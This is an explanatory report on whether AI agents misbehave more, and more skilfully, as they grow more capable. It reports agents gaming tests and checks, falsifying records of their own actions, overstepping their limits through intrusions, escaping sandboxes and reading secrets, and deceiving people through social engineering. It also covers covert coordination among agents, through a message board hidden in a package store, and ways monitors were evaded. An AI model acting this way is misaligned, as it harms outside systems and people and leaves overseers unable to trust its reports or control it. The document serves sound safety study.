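Researchers at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, found by far the largest changes between generations. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task, to see whether it had earned the pass. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that the trick mattered to its grade. AI judges made these decisions, and two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand as a check. The two agreed on 31 runs, and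 the judges matched them on all 31. They disagreed on the other eight, so even people who know the definition well can often differ over what counts as cheating.

The most striking figures come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents must fix real bugs in existing software. The software's maintainers have already fixed these bugs, so the solution may still be in the git history, the record of all changes to the code. In most of the violations, the agent looked up the solution there.

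| Developer | Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24.49% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73.47% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11.11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 1.92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68.27% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The rise came almost entirely from cheating on tasks that earlier models had passed without cheating. Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks that Opus 4.7 had passed without a violation, and the reverse happened once. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 70 and 1. The trend then reversed within a single release at each company.

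Part of the fall comes from how the researchers counted. A model that stops cheating on a task it can't solve will fail it, and the task then drops out of the table. Fable 5.1 didn't pass 13 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of them. But this effect is small, because Fable 5 still had a cheating rate of 66.7% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

A more serious doubt is whether the newest models had the same chance to cheat. The runs came from existing records, and access to the git history and the internet varied among them. If somebody had closed off the git history before testing Fable 5.1, it would have cheated less and failed more, as it does in the table. Luo and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall in cheating to better alignment. The reversal was also not universal. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another set of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra had no violations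 where GPT-5.6 Sol had ten, but Fable 5.1's rate was slightly higher than Fable 5's (2.99% against 1.49%).

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, helps to settle this because it gives every agent the same opportunity to cheat. Its ten categories of task make it clear in context that the agent should do its own work, but leave a way to cheat available. One task asks an agent to work out from a photograph where somebody took it, while data attached to the image points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to open the file counts as cheating. The software category again tests whether agents look for an existing fix in the git history. The table gives the cheating rates for software, for mathematical research (where an agent has to prove an open conjecture and can find a claimed proof), and on average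 across all ten categories.

| Agent | Software engineering | Mathematical research | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 62% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 82% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 92% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 52% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 98% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 98% | 78% |

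GPT-6 Astra looked up existing fixes in 0% of tasks and Fable 5.1 in 10%, almost exactly their rates on SWE-Bench Pro, so their improvement on that benchmark is probably real and not just the result of a sealed git history. But both models still cheated often on other kinds of task. Astra cheated in 90% of the mathematics runs, and in every run of a category that included factoring large numbers by hand in a mock interview. Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of a category where it prepared documents for a client and could find a competitor's version.

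Opus 5.5 improved much more broadly. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that Astra had the lowest rate, 48.2%, when the Center for AI Safety first published results, before it had tested Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 then scored 11.2%, although it still opened the claimed proof in most of the mathematics runs. The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also did best on a newer tracker by the safety company Gray Swan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, and that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the tracker's scenarios while Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%.

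Neither benchmark shows a steady decline in misbehaviour since earlier generations. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less than current ones even when they found an opportunity to cheat, in a comparison that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models' low rates may therefore be a recovery from higher rates in early and mid-2026 more than an improvement on 2025.

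### Why the results differ

Fixed tasks get easier as models improve. If an agent cheats only when it cannot solve a task honestly, its cheating rate is

cheating rate = (1 − h) × c

where h is the share of tasks it can solve honestly and c is how often it cheats on the rest. Suppose c stays at 40%. A model that can solve half the tasks will cheat on 20% of them, and a better model that can solve 90% will cheat on only 4%. If researchers then give the better model tasks of which it can solve half, its rate returns to 20%. Its propensity never changed. Real agents also cheat on tasks they could have solved, so the formula is too simple, but Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out that cheating has merely moved to harder problems. Their own data suggest how much difficulty matters. On nine problems whose tests reject some correct answers, and which are sometimes nearly impossible to pass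 honestly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote in the expected answers 44.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the other 145. CheatBench avoids the problem in part by using tasks that remain hard, such as open conjectures, and this may be one reason its rates are so high.

The studies also count different things. AISI counted attempts to cheat, while Luo and colleagues counted cheating only in runs that earned a pass. If an agent becomes better at cheating but doesn't try more often, Luo and colleagues' figure will rise and AISI's will stay the same. Individual results for GPT-5.6 Sol give very different impressions of the model. Its rate was 12.6% in AISI's exercises and 68.27% on SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR found that the model cheated more than any other it had tested before.

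Differences in what counts as cheating can also create an apparent trend. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, NIST identified three cases of GPT-5 using a solution it had found online, one of o3 doing so, and none among the other models, which were mostly older. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reported that 37.1% of all passes by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark involved cheating. Cheating may well have become much more common, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Kouremetis also counted agents that read the answers from the testing system itself. His percentage is also a share of successful runs rather than all runs, which makes it higher.

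Small details of the setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In the study by Li and colleagues, agents that had to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant application. In a chess task, the cheating rate fell sharply when Phan and colleagues told agents to show chess ability against other players instead of telling them to beat the best chess algorithms. A difference of 20 points between two model generations is hard to interpret if rewording one sentence can have a comparable effect.

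Developers also train against the cheats they know about. By 2026, looking up fixes in the git history was a well-known cheat, and six of the nine agents on CheatBench now rarely or never do it, including two that cheat on nearly everything else. Targeted training would explain this, but no published account shows that it was the cause. The models may instead be so good at programming that they seldom need to look up the answer. The mathematics results fit either explanation, since open conjectures are both less familiar as a test of honesty and much harder.

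Kouremetis found that telling agents to work legitimately, listing what they must not do and warning that cheating meant failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system, and four models cheated more often under instructions meant to stop them. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes limit cheating, and that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers". He adds that smarter models might find unintended ways round the restrictions.

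Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. If newer models recognise tests more often, their measured rates of misbehaviour will fall even if their conduct outside tests stays the same. For example, an agent might misbehave in 40% of situations it believes to be real and 5% of those it recognises as tests. Researchers would measure a rate of 33% if it recognised a fifth of its tests, and 12% for a successor with the same habits that recognised four fifths.

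The evidence is mixed on whether agents behave better when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive far less often in runs where it wrote that it was being tested, but on CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others. The CheatBench result is some reassurance about the low scores, but it covers only suspicions that agents wrote down. The comparison may also be unfair, because an agent that has found the bait has more reason both to suspect a test and to cheat. Researchers would learn more by giving the same model two versions of a task that differ only in how obviously they are tests.

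### Training as well as capability

None of these studies supports a general rule that more capable agents misbehave more or less often. AISI concludes from its flat results that the rate of misbehaviour depends substantially on how developers train a model. CheatBench's results suggest the same, since agents near the frontier have overall rates ranging from 11% to 78%, and two recent Claude models differ by 35 percentage points.

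Training can also raise the rate of misbehaviour. Blockchain.News' *Reinforcement Learning Drives Cheating 23x, Benchmark Finds* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases in one benchmark, compared with 0.6% for its counterpart DeepSeek-V3. This is a brief second-hand summary, and reinforcement learning also made R1-Zero better at reasoning, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of training from that of capability. The result fits the view that models learn to cheat from graders that reward it.

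Capability matters mainly because it gives an agent more ways to cheat. The larger gpt-oss model found loopholes that the smaller one never looked for, and Fable 5 cheated on tasks where Opus 4.7 had not. Whether a model uses the loopholes it finds seems to depend on its training, which developers can change between releases. This makes the rate of cheating hard to forecast. Extrapolating from Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 would have wrongly predicted that Fable 5.1 would cheat on nearly every task, and extrapolating from the latest results may be just as misleading.

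The rate of misbehaviour is also only one factor in expected harm, and it gives every case the same weight. During one of AISI's evaluations, a mistake in the setup had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. In a tally of runs with cheating, it would count the same as a web search for the answer. A developer could lower the rate by eliminating nearly all the searches, but an intrusion of this kind would be just as serious.

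## Does misbehaviour become more skilful and harder to detect?

An agent that searches the web for an answer and one that tries to break into its examiners' systems may be equally inclined to cheat, but the break-in takes far more skill. Four abilities matter most to the people who have to respond to misbehaviour.

Persistence, or continuing after setbacks, mainly makes containment harder, because an agent that finds one route closed looks for another. Planning, or taking steps that are only useful later, makes misbehaviour harder to notice, because each step can pass for ordinary work. Coordination between agents makes attribution harder, because no single agent did everything, and containment harder, because people have to stop all of them. Concealed misbehaviour takes longer to notice, and concealment can also undermine diagnosis and correction, because investigators may be working from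 false records and a developer can't easily tell whether a fix removed the behaviour or only hid it.

An agent can be strong in one of these and hopeless in another, and that seems to be the position at present.

### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which all four abilities appeared and an agent invented identities to deceive a software maintainer. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and without the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of the runs. Most were part of one sustained effort by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5.

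That agent tried to solve the challenge through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It researched the maintainers of a public open-source project and used its false identities to try to get malicious code approved. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer rejected the submission. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

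The agent showed planning by researching the maintainers, and persistence by considering a return under a new identity after it was challenged. One agent also coordinated with others by leaving public messages that offered to work together on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them, and stopping the first agent would not have undone this.

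The agent did worst at concealing its activity. It sent some of its traffic through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from, and this set off AISI's security alert on 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several other incidents of the summer. In his view, the agent went unnoticed for days because of human neglect, not its own skill. AISI largely accepts this and says that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. But it adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and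 depended on human vigilance, which may not reliably stop a more capable agent.

The runs are only weak evidence that skill at misbehaviour rises with capability. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a leading model, so capability can't explain the whole difference. The runs were not independent either, because some agents reused what others had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

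AISI says it had never before seen an agent use social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) against real targets. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, so this looks like a real change. But AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and the change may look bigger than it is because earlier cases were missed. The agent may also have thought the people were characters in an exercise, which would make its motives look less alarming but would not change how skilled it was at persuasion.

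### METR's inspection of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, looks for the same abilities in the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR assessed whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

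When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one test in which a METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. When agents attempted sabotage, they gave incoherent justifications and sometimes attracted a monitor's attention by checking whether the sabotage had worked.

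METR found that agents did poorly where they could not improve through repeated small attempts, or where such attempts were risky. Stealth is a clear example, because one failed attempt can alert everybody. Skill at concealment may therefore lag behind skill at programming for some time. But developers badly want agents with better strategic judgement for ordinary work, and agents could presumably use that judgement to misbehave too.

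METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them or appear to have finished them. Some of the apparent successes on METR's longest tasks involved cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knows of no agent that took extreme action to gain long-term power.

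An agent might start a rogue deployment simply to get more resources for its task. In one METR test, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It noted that the grader would check only the results, then found a free AI model online and used that instead. More computing power would also help with many tasks.

METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile AI, to test how much opportunity one would have to misbehave. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring his notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks that monitors with access to them would have caught him almost immediately. An AI agent would have to do much of that thinking in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch even a deeply misaligned Claude within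 days, or at most weeks, because it would need to take so many actions to achieve anything meaningful.

METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. The number of actions needed helps to explain the difference. If each action has a chance q of giving the agent away, and the chances are independent, then

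P(noticed after n actions) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the chance that people notice any one action, is 2%, and that this chance is independent for each action. People would notice a scheme of 10 actions 18% of the time and one of 100 actions 87% of the time. If a more skilful agent cut q to 0.5%, it could take 400 actions at the same 87% risk. These numbers are invented, and the independence assumption is doubtful, because an agent that finds a blind spot could act there repeatedly at no extra risk. Still, the example shows how a stealthier agent could expand a small rogue deployment into a large one even if people monitored just as carefully.

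### What the known incidents leave out

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also catalogues 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, two from companies that asked for anonymity, and 24 from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models). An AI grader scored each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Both were present in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

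No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs in any of the 44 incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The sample partly guarantees this result, because the catalogue can't include incidents that nobody detected. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

The five more deceptive incidents show that detection depends heavily on what the observer can see. A user generally sees a finished product and the agent's account of it, while a monitor may see every command and the reasoning behind it. 80,000 Hours describes a model that obtained an answer key and then took care that its score would not look suspicious. Someone who saw only the score would probably have been fooled, but a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have had a good chance of catching it. Such concealment is already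 a problem for ordinary users, who lack the time and tools to read long logs.

The findings of METR's inspection are probably too mild, because companies could redact private information and withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

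That exercise would be the best available test of whether agents' stealth is improving, but METR's *Updates* listed no second report by 23 November 2026. METR had published narrower work by then. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, the review questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low. The risk can be low while monitors are vulnerable if agents are still bad at finding and using the weaknesses. METR seems to expect agents to get better at this. On 6 October it warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what agents do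 as critical security infrastructure.

### Are stronger models harder to catch?

The incidents can't directly show whether misbehaviour becomes more skilful and harder to detect, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Researchers can test this directly in an experiment if they know which answers came from cheating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models on maths problems with planted loopholes. For four models, the question contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. For the other four, the grader accepted any negative number as correct. To identify cheating, the researchers changed the hint or removed the loophole and checked which answers then failed.

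They then had other AI models read the reasoning and judge whether each answer was honest. These monitors had 7, 14 or 72 billion weights. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of a monitor's accusations that are correct) with recall (R, the share of the cheats that it catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a monitor that catches 60 of 100 cheats and also flags 20 honest answers has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of about 0.67. A monitor can't get a high F1 by flagging every answer or only the most blatant cheats.

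Larger monitors did better in every setting, although the largest was not much better than the one with 14 billion weights. Cheating by stronger models was harder to detect. Wang and colleagues put this down to better written reasoning, which made a false solution look more like a real one. Detection grew harder even for the largest monitor, which was much larger than any of the cheating models.

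METR reached a compatible result with agents, described in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. It gave agents a side task alongside their official one and asked another model, the monitor, to flag any agent that was pursuing something else. How accurately the monitor detected this depended on its strength relative to the agent's. If that holds generally, more capable agents will be harder for any given monitor to catch, but not necessarily for monitors that improve alongside them.

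The maths experiment may also exaggerate how hard elaborate misbehaviour is to detect. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a small calculation, the models had to write out the calculation to use it, and the largest monitor could then catch them. The cheating it missed took almost no reasoning, too little to plan a supply-chain attack.

METR's evidence from the companies supports this. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that the most capable model at each company could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Monitors may therefore be best at catching the most ambitious plans, as long as agents keep writing their reasoning in a form that people and monitors can read. That could change if developers adopted a different kind of model, or if training encouraged models to make their reasoning look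 innocent. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained reasoning to look legible, which is some reassurance about the models of early 2026.

The present evidence suggests that stronger models are harder for a fixed monitor to catch, at least when the cheat is simple. Nobody has yet shown the same for long, complicated misbehaviour, where agents have so far made many obvious mistakes.

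### Do longer tasks make failures less coherent?

Skilful misbehaviour requires an agent to hold to a purpose over many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question whether more capable models will fail like that. They compare two ways of going wrong: making the same mistake consistently, as a model with a wrong goal would, and making different mistakes at random. To separate them, they use a standard statistical result:

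error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The study's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and three models each answer it four times.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
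|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Models A and B have the same average error, but A makes the same kind of error each time, while B's errors vary. An agent that always exaggerates its results resembles A. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file, sometimes stops early and sometimes does the job properly is closer to B.

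Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure for multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question by length, the longer ones were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate on average, so the fact that hard questions take longer does not fully explain the pattern. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases. A long attempt may therefore be partly a sign that a model has lost track of the task.

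Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As model size increased, the models improved faster at aiming for the right target than at moving steadily towards it.

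Incoherence is the proportion of a model's total error that comes from variance, or random error, so it can rise even when random error falls. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1 in a better model, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although total error falls from 10 to 2.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures would be easier to contain, since an agent with no stable purpose would not work around the people trying to stop it or hide what it had done. But they could be harder to diagnose and correct, because investigators might be unable to reproduce them and the developer would have no single habit to train away. Running a task several times and combining the answers reduces random errors, but agents often take actions that cannot be undone, such as sending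 an email, and this method cannot correct those.

The study was limited to tasks with clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the models' training goals matched them reasonably well. They worry that if a training goal is badly specified, bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a capable model would reliably do what its training rewarded instead of what people wanted. Reward hacking is this kind of failure, and they think their results make research on it more important. Their findings are therefore better evidence against agents with stable hidden goals than against skilful cheating.

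The measure also compares separate attempts, so it can miss a coherent plan within one of them. Mythos 5 behaved inconsistently across its runs at AISI, going out of scope in about a fifth of them, but in the most serious case an agent pursued a single plan through many steps. The agents also didn't need a shared hidden goal to cooperate, because AISI had given them all the same task.

Occasional misbehaviour of this kind is also hard to find in advance. If an agent does something dangerous in 2% of runs, a tester who runs it 30 times has a 55% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

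### When better behaviour leads to less checking

People can also make misbehaviour harder to catch by trusting well-behaved models more. AISI did not tell the agents in its July runs to avoid social engineering or to stay away from real systems. It says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed such instructions, and admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as capabilities advanced.

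A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still carry more risk if its developer trusts it more and so reviews it less. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs and its developer reviews 80% of runs closely enough to notice. Misbehaviour then goes unnoticed in 0.2% of runs. If a better-aligned successor misbehaves in only 0.4% of runs but the developer reviews only 20%, that figure rises to 0.32%, a 60% increase. The successor's greater skill would also make each missed case more dangerous.

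The developer could avoid this by reviewing as many runs as before, but review takes time, and a long record of good behaviour makes the reviews look wasteful. AISI has decided not to rely on such a record. It is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

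## How did small rule-breaking at OpenAI grow into the Hugging Face intrusion?

AISI's staff caught their agents' misbehaviour three days after it began. OpenAI's agents broke rules for more than two months before the company understood what they were doing, although some employees saw signs of it. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, came at the end of that period.

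### A message board in the package store

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. One of the few things the agent could reach was Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so that agents could install what they needed without going online. The agent tried to use the store to reach the internet. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

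On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. It seems to have doubted that this would work, since its reasoning, reproduced in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), included the words "but likely no". From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They didn't have to exploit any flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

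By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly using information on the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated training run, which did have some web access, found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The agents used these tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site, nearly seven weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected. Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but OpenAI describes no action that followed.

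### An alert, an outage and a fix

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the problem looked routine because a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms.

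The agents went on using the store so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with the known route closed. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or why it mattered, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier.

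The fix closed one security hole but didn't stop agents from looking for others. On 6 July, agents tried three times to get out through the rebuilt store and failed each time. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt store had been running for about 47 hours.

Later that day, agents began to leave messages in the names of folders, which they could still create. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board existed and never intended to release. Wiping the board had removed its messages but not anything the model had learned in training.

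### From a request for help to 700 attackers

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. The main board began with a single agent that had spent hours on a task it came to believe was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more inclined to attack, because the investigators don't say how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched.

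On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own commands on those servers. According to OpenAI, agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

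At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. The attack was therefore already much weaker, perhaps by luck, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Most of the attackers had not found a way in themselves. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have been social engineering. But the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Testing an agent alone could therefore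 badly underestimate how readily it would misbehave among other agents.

### An attack for no gain

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly hoped Hugging Face held clues about how the scorer worked and could be fooled. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI (2026) was therefore at most half right when it first disclosed its part in the incident, on 21 July, and said that the agents had been after the answers to the test. Among 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60 mainly wanted clues about the scorer, and about 30 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

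The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

This mixture of technical skill and poor judgement fits what METR had found at four AI companies in the spring. The agents on the board also overwrote one another's work and made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. But together the agents did things that a lone agent could not. Some that had little computing budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One long-running agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that took them recruited the volunteers.

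The agents had also become better at concealment. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined (about 7%) contained places where an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small trials like this one, aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. The agents, like those in METR's catalogue of earlier incidents, do not seem to have effectively erased evidence from their logs, but they had learned to falsify new entries.

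OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues could not address this because they had not seen OpenAI's report before they published.

### Seventy-two days

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

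The table shows the number of days from each earlier event to the 19 July alert. The date of the late May sighting is approximate.

| Event | Date | Days until 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| First known file that an agent left in the store | 20 April | 90 |
| First attempt to get out that OpenAI describes | 8 May | 72 |
| First sighting by an internal team | about 26 May | about 54 |
| Alert that responders investigated | 27 June | 22 |
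| Security incident after the outage | 5 July | 14 |
| Agents back on the internet after the fix | 8 July | 11 |
| Start of the intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems in about two days, but OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July, 78 days after the first escape attempt. OpenAI shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

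For about 54 of the 72 days, somebody at OpenAI had already seen part of what the agents were doing. The agents spent the last six days breaking further into OpenAI's own systems, and this activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alarm.

Even after the final alert, at 12:03 UTC, responders took five and a half hours to begin shutting down the runs, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created a new administrator account. Some of these agents ran on a different research model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping the original agents would not have been enough, because others could still use what they had stolen.

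### What the agents learned in training

OpenAI reviewed the training runs to find out where the behaviour came from. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and also earned a reward. Probing of this kind became more frequent over one of the runs that contributed to the research model.

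By contrast, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat over one training run, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Anyone who tracked only the total would have missed that rise. OpenAI thinks the habit began as a side effect of training agents to collaborate using an official tool, and that some then started working together without it.

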